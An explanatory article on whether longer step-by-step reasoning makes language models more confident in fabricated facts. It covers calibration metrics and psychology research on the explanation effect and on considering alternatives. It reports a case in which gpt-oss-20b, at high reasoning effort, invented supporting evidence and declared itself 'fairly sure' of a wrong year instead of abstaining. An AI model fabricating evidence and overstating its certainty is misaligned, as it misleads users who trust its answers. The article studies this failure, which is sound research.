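# Does Longer Step-by-Step Reasoning Make Language Models More Confident in Fabricated Facts?

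## What the question means and how confidence is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes give false answers that sound certain, such as a wrong birthday or an invented dissertation title. Since 2024, many of these models have written out reasoning before they answer, which has improved their results in mathematics and programming. The effect of this reasoning is less clear when the model doesn't know the fact in question. People who explain how something could be true often come to think it more likely, and a model may similarly become more confident in a date as it reasons towards it.

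*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) includes one such case in full. The question comes from SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, and asks in what year John Mylopoulos, a professor at the University of Toronto, became a Fellow of the AAAI, a learned society for artificial intelligence. The researchers asked gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, to answer "only when you are sure of it" and otherwise to say "I don't know". They ran the model at two reasoning-effort settings. On low effort, it wrote a few lines in which it considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, leaned towards 2012, noted the uncertainty and answered "I don't know".

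On high effort, the model wrote pages. It considered 2008 and 2004 before suggesting "maybe in 2005", then supported that year with a half-remembered announcement, a line on a CV, and a list on the AAAI website that included Mylopoulos's name. It had no internet connection, so it could not check any of these. Near the end it wrote "I'm fairly sure it's 2005", and it answered 2005. The correct year is 1993. At least one of the details is also false. The model dated the first AAAI Fellows to 2001, but AI Magazine's *Congratulations to the 2000 AAAI Fellows!* shows that there were Fellows in 2000.

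One pair of runs proves little, because the model picks its words partly at random and another run on high effort might have ended in "I don't know". The two runs also favoured different years. Researchers have to define a model's confidence before they can test whether long reasoning regularly has this effect.

### How a model writes, and what a reasoning budget limits

A language model takes in a text and returns a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the result. If x is the question and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is

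P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Every factor depends on all the text before it, so a guess the model wrote in its third sentence is part of the input by the thirtieth, along with the user's question.

A model's chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the step-by-step text it writes before its final answer. A reasoning model is one whose developers trained it to write a long chain of thought. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, its models may produce from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens on a single problem. The reasoning budget is the amount of reasoning a model is allowed or told to write. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) defines it as an upper limit B on the number of reasoning tokens. At B = 0 the model answers directly, and the paper's other settings allow about 128, 512 and 2,048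 tokens. Commercial services now mostly offer named effort levels, such as "low" and "high", instead of a number.

### Fabricated facts, slips and abstentions

Language models make several kinds of error, and reasoning affects each differently. A fabricated fact is a specific, false claim that a model produces without the knowledge to support it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, for example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Zhao and colleagues model such questions as "arbitrary facts", in which every candidate answer is equally likely to be right. With 365 possible dates and no knowledge of the person, a model has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing correctly, however long it reasons.

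A slip is an error in working from information the model has. Kalai and colleagues give the example of counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK, which models got wrong although the word was in the prompt. *TrAC* (2026) has an invented algebra example in which the model reaches x − 2 = 8, correctly derives x = 10, and then copies out 8 as its answer. More steps or a second check can correct a slip. *Beyond Calibration* (2026), which sorts errors by hand, makes the same distinction. Its "reasoning failure" category covers wrong answers that come from flawed reasoning and contain no fabricated knowledge.

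Many real questions require both recall and reasoning. To say which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died, a model has to recall when he died and when the band's albums came out, then match the dates. Reasoning can do the matching, but if the model never learned when Picasso died, it can only guess the year.

The third possible outcome is abstention, where the model declines to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". In the Mylopoulos case, the low-effort run abstained and the high-effort run fabricated. Both runs would score zero if only right answers counted, so Zhao and colleagues grade every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

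### Three measures of confidence

Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer, given all the text before them. Anyone with access to the model's output probabilities can calculate it without asking the model for its confidence. Long answers score lower than short ones because more probabilities are multiplied together, so Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean over the answer's tokens. The corrected score still measures the probability of a particular wording, which only loosely reflects confidence in the claim. If the probability is split between "New York" and "New York City", each string scores low even when nearly all the probability is on the same place. *I-CALM* (2026) cites such distortions from wording and length as a reason to prefer asking the model for its confidence. The score also depends on the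 text before the answer. Kim and Kang stress that the same answer has one token probability after a bare question and another after a longer prompt, and a chain of thought adds a great deal of text to the prompt.

Stated confidence is the probability or verbal rating that a model gives when asked how likely its answer is to be right. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) have the model choose from ten bands, from "Almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). The method works even on commercial models that hide their probabilities, which is largely why it is popular. But the rating is itself generated text, so a model can write "90%" even if it assigned its answer a different probability.

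Willingness to answer can be measured only when the model is free to abstain. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, measures it in two stages. The model first answers a question and rates its confidence, without being told about the second stage. It then sees its answer again, along with its reasoning trace if it wrote one, and chooses either to commit, which sends the answer to an imaginary user, or to abstain. Each question yields only a yes or a no, so the measure becomes informative as a rate over many questions.

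The three measures could differ in the Mylopoulos trace. Once the trace contains the words "So answer: 2005", the token probability of 2005 is likely to be close to 1, because hardly any other continuation is plausible. If asked to rate its confidence at the same point, the model might still give 60%, given how often the date is described as unconfirmed in the trace. Whether the model then answers depends on a threshold as well as on confidence. Suppose a right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns nothing. If wrong answers are not penalized, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining at any probability p above zero of being right. If a wrong answer loses a point, the expected score is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so answering scores better on average only when p exceeds one half. A change in the penalty can therefore change how often a model abstains without changing its confidence.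 Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks do not penalize wrong answers more than abstentions, and so reward models for guessing.

Kumaran describes two accounts of what a model's stated confidence rating might represent. In the first, the rating is a noisy estimate of the model's evidence that its answer is right, and the model abstains when that estimate falls below some threshold. In the second, the rating combines that evidence with a separate component tied to the decision, which is a readiness to stand by the answer regardless of its merits. If the second account holds, reasoning could raise both stated confidence and the rate of answering without improving the evidence. Two studies can then report opposite effects of reasoning on "confidence" and both be correct, because they measured different things.

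### Scoring confidence against the truth

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) credits the idea to the statistician A. P. Dawid, who explained it in 1982 using a weather forecaster. The forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Similarly, when a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are right.

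Expected calibration error, or ECE, puts a number on the mismatch. Researchers sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, often ten equal bands, and average the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

Here N is the number of answers, nₖ the number in group k, aₖ the share of that group that is right and cₖ its average confidence. Zero is perfect. The Brier score works answer by answer:

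Brier = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. AUROC (the name comes from signal detection, "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve") asks only about ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

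AUROC = P(p₊ > p₋) + ½ × P(p₊ = p₋)

with p₊ the confidence of the right answer and p₋ that of the wrong one. A value of 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

Suppose a model answers ten questions directly, gets four right, and reports 70% confidence in each answer. It then reasons before answering the same ten questions, gets five right, and reports 90% confidence in each.

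| | Direct answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Average confidence | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Confidence minus accuracy | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| ECE | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Brier score | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For the first Brier score, confidence is off by 0.3 on each of the four right answers and by 0.7 on each of the six wrong ones, which gives (4 × 0.09 + 6 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.33. The same calculation for the second gives (5 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.41. ECE equals the gap between average confidence and accuracy here because all ten answers fall in one group. The model became more accurate, but its confidence became a worse guide because it rose by 0.20 while accuracy rose by only 0.10.

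AUROC does not reflect any of this, because a model that gives every answer the same rating does not rank its answers. AUROC can also make a poorly calibrated model look good. If the five right answers had 90% confidence and the five wrong ones 80%, AUROC would be a perfect 1 but ECE would be a poor 0.45. ECE has the opposite weakness. A model that gave 40% to all ten of its direct answers would have an ECE of zero, but a user could not tell which four to believe. The Brier score responds to both faults but does not separate them, so careful studies report more than one of these measures.

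### What would show inflation

A rise in confidence is no fault in itself. If reasoning brings back something the model did learn, its confidence ought to go up. The sign of inflation is that confidence in wrong answers rises without a matching gain in accuracy. Hiremath and Hiremath track the overall balance with an overconfidence gap, average confidence minus accuracy at a given budget B:

OG(B) = Conf(B) − Acc(B)

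That average can hide changes in confidence because reasoning often changes the answer. The two Mylopoulos runs leaned towards different years, so comparing one run's confidence in 2012 with the other's confidence in 2005 would not show how reasoning affected confidence in either year. Abstention adds a further problem. If a model answers more questions after longer reasoning, the average covers a different set of questions, and the added ones are probably those the model found hardest.

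The cleaner test holds the answer fixed. Kim and Kang do this for prompts in general by keeping the question, answer and correctness label the same and varying only the text in which they measure the token probability. Applied to reasoning, the same design would measure confidence in "2005" once after the question alone and once after the full trace. Accuracy cannot change because the answer is the same, so any increase in confidence in a wrong answer is inflation. Yoon and colleagues track confidence within a trace by stopping it at successive points and having the model give an answer and a confidence rating at each. If the answer stays the same from one point to the next, a change in the rating reflects the text in between.

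A drawback of fixing the answer is that the token probability of "2005" after the bare question may describe an answer the model never gave to that question. The test isolates the effect of the reasoning text on one claim, but it has to be used alongside ordinary comparisons in which the model answers freely.

### Switching reasoning on and making it longer

"More reasoning" can refer to a model using a chain of thought instead of answering directly, or to it using a long chain of thought instead of a short one. The model might retrieve stored facts in the first few hundred tokens and only elaborate on a guess in the next few thousand, so a benefit in one comparison would not show a benefit in the other.

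In some models, researchers can turn reasoning off without changing the training. Yoon and colleagues do this with Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, by starting its reply with an empty reasoning section. Most of their other comparisons pair a reasoning model with a related model that was trained separately, so the two differ in training as well as reasoning. Depending on the model, Zhao and colleagues lengthen the reasoning by setting a higher effort level, allowing more tokens, or adding the word "Wait" each time the model is about to stop, which makes it continue.

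With newer commercial models, outside researchers cannot always control whether a model reasons separately from how long it reasons. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra does not allow reasoning to be turned off, so they can vary only the amount. Earlier Claude models let users set a maximum number of reasoning tokens, as Anthropic's *extended thinking* guide describes. For current Claude models, Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that the effort level affects both how often the model reasons and how deeply, and that a simple factual question may get no reasoning. Raising Claude's effort from low to high in an experiment therefore switches reasoning on for some questions and lengthens it for others. The service reports how many reasoning tokens each answer used, so researchers can separately analyse the questions that used none at the lower setting.

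## How explaining a possibility makes people more confident in it

Psychologists have run similar comparisons on people since the 1970s. They ask one group to write down how something could be true, and ask another group to explain the opposite or to explain nothing. Then they ask everyone how likely it is. The explanation effect is the increase in how likely people think something is after they explain how it could be true. The experimenters choose what each participant explains, and often make it up, so being asked to explain something is not evidence that it is true.

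### The first experiments

Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, trace the effect to an experiment that Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz published in 1977. Participants read detailed case histories of psychiatric patients, then explained in writing why an event, such as a suicide or a contribution to the Peace Corps, might have occurred later in the patient's life. They knew the event was hypothetical, but those who had explained it still thought the patient more likely to do such a thing.

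Sherman, Skov, Hervitz and Stock (1981) asked participants to explain a hypothetical result on an anagram test that they were about to take. Those who explained a success came to think success more likely. Hirt and Markman also list this experiment among those in which explaining changed later behaviour. This makes the result harder to interpret, because if explaining a success leads people to try harder, their higher expectations may be partly justified. By contrast, explaining a past fact, such as the year in which John Mylopoulos became a Fellow of the AAAI, cannot change it.

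Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, tested whether people would keep a belief they had explained after the evidence for it was discredited. They gave Stanford students the files of two firefighters, one successful and one not, with each firefighter's answers to five dilemmas that offered a risky and a cautious choice. The successful firefighter preferred risk in half the sets and caution in the other half. The students wrote a page explaining the relationship they saw between risk preference and success. Two thirds then read that the researchers had made up the crucial information, had given other students the reverse, and did not know the true relationship.

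All the students then estimated how often good and poor firefighters would choose the risky option in five new dilemmas. Among students who had read that risk-takers succeed, those who never received a correction expected good firefighters to choose risk more often than poor ones, by 42 percentage points. Those who had learned that this was invented still expected a difference of 32 points. Students who had read the opposite expected good firefighters to choose risk less often, by about 5 points with the correction and 11 without it. A comparison group that saw neither the files nor the correction expected good firefighters to choose risk more often, by 19 points. Both beliefs were weaker among students who received the correction, but the differences were too small to rule out chance.

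Everyone who saw the files in that experiment also wrote an explanation, so Anderson and colleagues could not tell what the explanation contributed. They ran a second experiment with 60 students, only some of whom explained the relationship before the correction. The gap in the table is the average score of students who read that risk-takers succeed minus the average score of those who read the opposite. A gap of zero would mean that the invented files no longer affected the scores.

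| Gap between the two sets of students | Not corrected, did not explain | Corrected after explaining | Corrected, did not explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices by good minus poor firefighters (percentage points) | 111.4 | 74.3 | 53.5 |
| The same, for five new dilemmas (percentage points) | 80.6 | 67.6 | 36.0 |
| Predictions about four new trainees (scored from −4 to 4) | 5.2 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

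Corrected students kept some of their belief even when they had not been asked to explain it, but those who had explained it kept more. On the new dilemmas, the gap between corrected students was 84% as large as the gap between uncorrected students if they had explained, and 45% as large if they had not. These percentages are rough because each average comes from only ten students. The effect of explaining could have been chance on the first measure alone, but it was statistically significant on the three measures combined.

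The students' explanations were simple. Those who had to explain why risk helps often described a firefighter who enters a fire while a timid colleague stands by. Those who had to explain why caution helps described one who weighs the dangers before acting. In the first experiment, some students only restated that the better firefighter had made the riskier choices, without giving a cause. Their beliefs persisted less after the correction than those of students who had offered a general principle. The second experiment showed the same tendency, but too weakly to count as a replication. If the tendency is real, the length of an explanation matters less than whether it contains a reason that still seems good after the evidence has been withdrawn.

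Anderson and colleagues accept that an individual student might have been rational to hold on to the belief. A student who thought of a good reason for caution had learned something that did not depend on the invented files, and explaining might also have reminded a student of real evidence. But the researchers decided which belief each student would form, and other students held on to the opposite belief just as readily. The two groups could not both be right, because risk-taking cannot be both more and less useful to firefighters than the students had first supposed.

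Hirt and Markman report that other researchers have since found the effect in predictions about elections and sporting events. They also cite a 1983 experiment by Anderson in which people remained more confident in a theory a week after explaining it.

### Two accounts of the effect

The older account relies on the availability heuristic, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1973. People judge how likely something is by how easily examples of it come to mind. To explain why a patient might commit suicide, a participant has to find facts in the case history that point that way and link them into a story. The participant then recalls these facts more easily than facts that point elsewhere, so suicide seems likely when the experimenter asks about it. The participant does not allow for how the earlier task made the supporting facts easier to recall.

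If ease of recall is what matters, people should not need a causal explanation to become more confident in a possibility. Carroll (1978) made this argument in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* and tested it before the American presidential election by having students imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Hirt and Markman count the study among the demonstrations of the effect. Anderson, New and Speer (1985), in *Argument Availability as a Mediator of Social Theory Perseverance*, instead argued that a belief depends on the relative availability of causal arguments, so arguments for the other side should also affect it.

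Research on memory also links ease of recall to confidence. Koriat (2008) cites several studies in which people were more confident in answers they retrieved faster, whether or not the answers were correct. In one, Kelley and Lindsay (1993) showed people possible answers before a general-knowledge test. Seeing these answers, without any explanation, led participants to give them faster and more confidently, even when they were wrong.

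Koehler proposed a different account in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review of experiments in which people explained or imagined something. To explain how a possibility could be true, Koehler argues, a person temporarily assumes that it is true and asks how plausibly it accounts for the evidence. Suppose that a patient's history mentions that she gave away most of her belongings. A participant explaining a suicide assumes that it happened and asks how her history led to it, instead of asking what will become of her. The gifts then look like preparation for death, although a participant explaining a spell in the Peace Corps would read them as generosity. The participant also searches the history for other signs of despair and passes over signs of recovery. By the time the experimenter asks for a probability, the suicide seems to fit the history well, and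 the participant has not considered how well other outcomes would fit it.

Both accounts fit the experiments on patients and firefighters, because on either account, explaining a possibility leaves a person with more supporting material in mind when they judge it. But if Koehler is right, any task that requires a person to treat a hypothesis as true should raise their confidence in it, even if they produce no arguments. If the availability account is right, such a task should have little effect unless it makes supporting material easier to recall. Rehearsing the relevant facts without assuming the hypothesis is true should also raise confidence if availability is the cause, but Koehler's account gives no reason to expect this.

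Another test would be to have participants explain why risk-takers make good firefighters and then rate whether an ambiguous new file supports that hypothesis. If explaining only made the earlier arguments easier to recall, participants should rate the file as anyone else would, then weigh it alongside the mostly supportive arguments they remember. If they are still treating the hypothesis as true, they should see the file itself as supporting it.

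Under the availability account, people could be responding either to how many arguments they recall or to how easily they recall them. One later experiment tested this by asking some participants for many reasons for a reported outcome and others for only a few. After learning that the report was false, those who had listed many reasons rated the outcome as less likely than those who had listed few. Many reasons are harder to find, and participants seem to have taken that difficulty as a sign that the outcome was improbable. This suggests that ease matters more than number. The result is also compatible with Koehler's account, since a hypothesis that takes effort to defend may look like a poor fit. On either interpretation, a longer explanation can leave a person less convinced than a short one.

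The two accounts suggest different ways to reduce the effect. If it comes from having more arguments for one side, adding arguments for the other should help. If it comes from an assumption that the person never fully drops, considering any serious alternative may be enough. Hirt and Markman designed their experiments to test this.

### Explaining a childhood event that may never have happened

Experiments on childhood events are more similar to the case of fabricated facts than experiments on a patient's future or a theory about firefighters. A childhood event either happened or did not, and a participant who does not remember it can only judge how plausible it seems.

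In 1996, Garry, Manning, Loftus and Sherman asked participants to rate, from 1 to 8, how confident they were that each event on a list had happened to them as children. Two weeks later, participants imagined some of the events and then rated the whole list again. Among events first rated in the lower half of the scale, confidence rose for 34% of those they imagined and 25% of those they did not. The researchers called this difference imagination inflation. In *Explain this* (2005), Sharman, Manning and Garry replaced imagining with explaining. Participants explained how four of eight events could have happened to them before the age of ten, and afterwards they were more confident that those four had happened than that the other four had.

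Pezdek and Eddy objected that imagination inflation was only regression to the mean. Any rating contains some random error. A very low rating is more likely than others to have erred on the low side, so a second rating tends to be higher, whatever the person does in between. Very high ratings tend to fall for the same reason. When Pezdek and Eddy repeated the experiment with younger and older adults, low ratings did rise and high ratings did fall. This happened for events that participants imagined, for events they could have been asked to imagine but were not, and for the rest of the list.

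Garry and a new group of colleagues agreed that regression was at work but denied that it explained the result. Regression should raise low ratings by the same amount whether or not a person imagined the event, so any extra rise for imagined events needs another cause. They found an extra rise in Pezdek and Eddy's own data, where events with low first ratings gained an average of 1.20 points if participants imagined them and 0.76 if they did not. The comparison rests on only four events, and it is significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in one direction. However, two other research groups had found the same pattern.

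The reply is convincing on the main point, but the figures also show how much the objection matters. Confidence rose for a quarter of the low-rated events that people did not imagine. Without that comparison, imagination would have seemed to explain the whole 34%, when it can account for only nine percentage points. Selecting a language model's least confident answers, letting it reason, and measuring the rise in confidence could overstate the effect of reasoning in the same way.

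The experiments show that explaining a past event makes people more confident that it happened, but Garry and colleagues insist that this confidence is different from a false memory. People are confident that their births occurred as their mothers describe them, for example, without remembering them. The researchers also had no record of what had really happened, so they could not check participants' confidence ratings against the truth. Explaining an event may have brought back a real memory for some participants, in which case higher confidence was appropriate. The experiments therefore do not show how much of the increase in confidence was mistaken.

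### Whether more thinking has the same effect

A simpler theory is that any additional thought, including explanation, makes people more confident. Shynkaruk and Thompson (2006) had people judge whether the conclusions of syllogisms, short deductive arguments, followed from their premises. Participants gave a quick first answer, then a second after more time to think. They were more confident in their second answers, even when those answers were no more accurate. Thinking time may not be the whole reason, because they had also already seen the problem and committed to an answer.

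More information can have a similar effect. *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies in which people's confidence rose faster than their accuracy as they received more relevant information. In one, experts in college football predicted the results of games (described in The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate*, 2011). Tsai and colleagues suggest that people can combine only a limited amount of information, but are as confident as if they had used all of it well. In the betting experiment in *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), sports fans who knew the teams' names won less money than fans who did not, but still believed the names had helped them.

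But information does not always have this effect. In a 1986 experiment, people estimated quantities and gave a range for each that they thought would very probably contain the true value. Their ranges were too narrow, as is usual in such tasks. With more information, they gave wider ranges and more accurate estimates, so they became less overconfident.

Giving reasons for one's own judgement is closer to what a reasoning model does. Sieck, Quinn and Schooler (1999) tested its effects in two experiments in *Justification effects on the judgment of analogy*. Students read pairs of short stories and rated how sound the match between them was from 1 to 5. Some pairs shared a plot. For example, in one story a hawk makes peace with a hunter by giving him feathers for his arrows, and in the other a country makes peace with its neighbour by selling it computers for its missiles. Other pairs had different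 plots and shared only surface features, such as a bird and a hunter. Before rating each pair, one group wrote down the reasons for their rating, another wrote out the first story from memory, and a third did a crossword.

In the first experiment, with 72 students, the average rating was 3.8 after giving reasons, 3.7 after recalling the story and 3.4 after the crossword. The reasons were one-sided, with each student mentioning about 46 similarities and only 7 differences over the twelve pairs. Sieck and colleagues repeated the experiment with 128 students and again found higher ratings among those who gave reasons. These students rated surface matches 3.5 on average, compared with 2.8 after the crossword and 3.0 among students who rated the pairs at once. They rated true analogies 3.9, almost the same as the other groups did. Giving reasons thus made students worse at telling a good match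 from a superficial one, although the first experiment had found only a slight, non-significant tendency in that direction. Sieck and colleagues think that students find a shared plot harder to put into words than a shared detail such as a bird, so they write about the detail and then give it more weight.

The students rated how well two stories matched, and they could give a high rating without being confident in it. For evidence on confidence itself, Sieck and colleagues cite an experiment by Wilson and LaFleur (1995), in which people who analysed their reasons for acting in a certain way predicted their own behaviour less accurately but more confidently. Students who recalled a story did not defend any judgement, yet their ratings also rose, clearly in the first experiment and marginally in the second. Sieck and colleagues take this to mean that going over the material is enough to strengthen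 the features the stories share, which is closer to the availability account of the explanation effect than to Koehler's. This is weak evidence against Koehler, because the students knew they would have to rate the match and may already have been looking for one.

Rozenblit and Keil (2002) found that explaining can also lower confidence. They asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood everyday devices such as a zip, a flush toilet and a cylinder lock. After writing a detailed, step-by-step account of how a device worked, participants rated their understanding of it lower than before. Rozenblit and Keil called the original overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

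The two findings are compatible, partly because they concern different kinds of confidence. Rozenblit and Keil's participants rated their own understanding, and someone who fails to explain how a lock works does not start to doubt that it does. The tasks also differ in how easily people can notice a bad explanation. Explaining a lock requires describing the steps from the key to the bolt, so people notice when they cannot supply one. The firefighter task has no such check, because almost anyone can think of a reason why boldness or caution would help and stop there. Rozenblit and Keil also tested factual knowledge, such as the capitals of countries, and found that ratings fell less than for devices. A capital or a date has no mechanism to explain, so people may be able to keep adding plausible details without reaching a step they cannot supply.

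## Why opposing reasons and alternatives lower confidence in people

People are usually too confident when they answer factual questions. In experiments from the 1970s, answers that participants called certain were wrong about 20% of the time, and participants were willing to bet money on them. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) considered two possible causes. People might have a fair sense of what they know but express it badly in numbers, or they might look mainly for evidence that supports the answer they already favour. Training with feedback had improved people's calibration, which suggests that the numbers are part of the problem, but the improvement did not carry over to tasks with different content. The researchers therefore tested whether writing down the reasons they normally neglect would make people less overconfident.

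### Reasons for and against an answer

Each question had two possible answers. One question, for example, asked whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. In the first experiment, 73 volunteers answered ten questions by choosing an answer and giving a probability from 50% to 100% that it was right. They then answered ten more using a table with spaces for reasons for and against each answer. Before choosing, they wrote down every reason they could find, including vague memories and gut feelings, and rated the strength of each from 1 to 7. This took about three minutes per question.

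Calibration improved a lot. Participants got more answers right and were less confident on average, and most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers they rated at 90% or more. Practice seems unlikely to explain the improvement, even though everyone had answered the ordinary questions first, because calibration in the second experiment showed no steady trend from one set of ten questions to the next.

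The second experiment, with 200 new volunteers, tested which kinds of reasons affected calibration. Participants chose an answer, wrote down one or two reasons, and then gave a probability. One group wrote the best reason supporting their answer, another wrote the best reason contradicting it, and a third wrote one of each. Writing a contradicting reason significantly improved calibration, though by less than the full table had, while writing a supporting reason had no effect. Writing one of each improved calibration slightly, but that could have been due to chance.

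Koriat and colleagues infer that people already think of a supporting reason when they judge an answer, so writing it down adds nothing. The explanation effect probably appeared in the firefighter experiments because they assigned each student a claim to explain, whereas these volunteers explained an answer they had just chosen and had probably begun to justify. The result makes it unlikely that the table worked simply by making people try harder, since writing a supporting reason takes effort too.

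People found it hard to think of contradicting reasons. Eleven of the 66 who had to give one wrote only or mostly supporting reasons. The researchers left these 11 out of the main analysis, but the improvement was still significant with them included. In the group that gave one reason of each kind, the contradicting reason often only qualified the supporting one. Another 44 people wrote a reason for each answer before choosing, and their calibration did not improve either. Koriat and colleagues say they do not fully understand this, but suggest that producing even one supporting reason may bias people towards the answer it supports, unless they then look for every reason on the other side.

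The reasons participants wrote down in the first experiment help explain their confidence. The table shows the correlation between confidence in an answer and the reasons the participant listed, across 620 answers from 62 people.

| Kind of reason | Number of reasons | Strength of the first reason | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the chosen answer | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Against the rejected answer | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
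| For the rejected answer | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Against the chosen answer | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

Participants were more confident when they had strong reasons for their answer, but strong reasons against it made almost no difference, even though they had just written them down. Writing contradicting reasons nevertheless improved calibration. Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to look for these reasons lowers people's confidence overall, but that people still use supporting reasons to decide which answers deserve more confidence. If so, the exercise would improve calibration more than AUROC, because lowering every rating by the same amount doesn't change their order.

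These results come from one laboratory, and later researchers had trouble repeating them. Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007), in *Option fixation*, cite failed attempts from 1982 and 1992. They propose a different explanation for overconfidence, which leads to a different remedy.

### Judging each answer separately

According to Sieck and colleagues, when people read a question with two options, one quickly feels more familiar. They provisionally treat it as true, search their memory for related facts, and build an explanation for why it is true. They then choose that option unless the explanation fails badly, and their confidence depends on how good the explanation seems and how easily the facts came to mind. The other option gets little attention. The researchers call this option fixation, and it closely resembles Koehler's account of the explanation effect. If this account is right, seriously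 considering the other option should be enough to lower people's confidence, even if they find no reasons against their own answer.

To test this, Sieck and colleagues gave 184 students 30 questions about personal finance, each with two options. Some students rated their confidence in the ordinary way. Others judged each option separately, imagining that it was the only one they had seen, and gave a probability from 0% to 100% that it was true. Their two ratings did not have to add up to 100%, so the researchers converted them:

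Confidence in A = C(A) / (C(A) + C(B))

where C is the rating for each option. A student who gave one option 80% and the other 40% would have a confidence of 80 / 120, or 67%, in the first. Students who judged the options separately were less confident and less overconfident, with no significant change in accuracy.

Their confidence also depended more on how plausible the wrong option was. One question asked which type of car insurance pays for damage to your own car after an accident you caused. Some students saw the right answer, collision insurance, paired with liability insurance, which 35% of high-school students had chosen in an earlier survey. Others saw it paired with comprehensive insurance, which only 11% had chosen. Among students who chose an answer before rating it, replacing plausible wrong options with less plausible ones raised confidence by 0.15 standard deviations in the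 ordinary procedure and by 0.67 in the separate one. Accuracy rose by about the same amount in both, so confidence ratings in the ordinary procedure hardly reflected how much easier the questions had become.

In a second experiment, with 141 students, one group also had to assume that each option was true and explain why before rating it. This group was the least overconfident, and was even underconfident on some questions. Confidence in the chosen answer fell when students explained both options instead of one.

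Part of the fall in confidence comes from the formula. If a student rates two options at 80% and 40%, and exactly one is right, the ratings add up to more than 100%. The researchers scale the ratings to total 100%, which lowers the 80% to 67%. The experiments do not show that students would have made the same adjustment if they had compared the options themselves.

Some psychologists also doubt that overconfidence comes from one-sided thinking. Juslin, Winman and Olsson argued in 2000 that tricky questions and random error are enough to produce it. Even if people have an accurate sense of how likely they are to be right, random error in the numbers they report will make very high ratings exceed accuracy on average, through the same regression to the mean that affected the childhood-event ratings. This could account for much ordinary overconfidence. But it gives no reason to expect that judging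 options separately would reduce overconfidence, so experiments that change how people think are better evidence for one-sided thinking than overconfidence alone.

### Considering the opposite

Explaining an alternative can also weaken the explanation effect itself. *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* (Litchfield and Fan, 2007) describes a 1982 experiment in which Anderson used the firefighter files again. After explaining one relationship between risk-taking and success, participants learned that the files were fictional. Some then explained the opposite relationship, which significantly reduced the bias, although they still leaned towards the one they had explained first. Describing both relationships before reading the files worked equally well.

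Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, traced several biases to people's failure to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They tested whether considering such possibilities would help people weigh new evidence about social issues and check their impressions of someone's personality. Hirt and Markman report that explicit instructions to consider alternatives helped, but warning participants about bias and telling them to "be unbiased" did not. Motivation may still matter. In a 1995 experiment by Schuette and Fazio, people who expected to have to justify their judgements and have them compared with experts' weighed the evidence without bias.

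The same remedy also reduces anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts in a real-world setting were less affected by the number after listing arguments against it.

### Explaining any second possibility

When a question has only two outcomes, a second explanation could work through several processes, and Hirt and Markman compared three. People might average the two possibilities they had explained. They might become confused and choose an answer near the middle of the scale. Or they might realise that the matter is less predictable than they had thought and start to imagine further possibilities, including ones nobody had asked them to explain. Hirt and Markman favoured this last account, which they call simulation.

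Testing the accounts against each other required more than two possible outcomes. In the first study, 307 students read about a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter. Each firefighter had made two risky and two cautious choices, so the files showed no relationship between risk-taking and success. Some students explained why the relationship might be positive, negative or absent. Others explained two of these possibilities, one after the other, and a control group did mathematics problems. All the students then rated what they thought the true relationship was, from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), with 7 meaning none.

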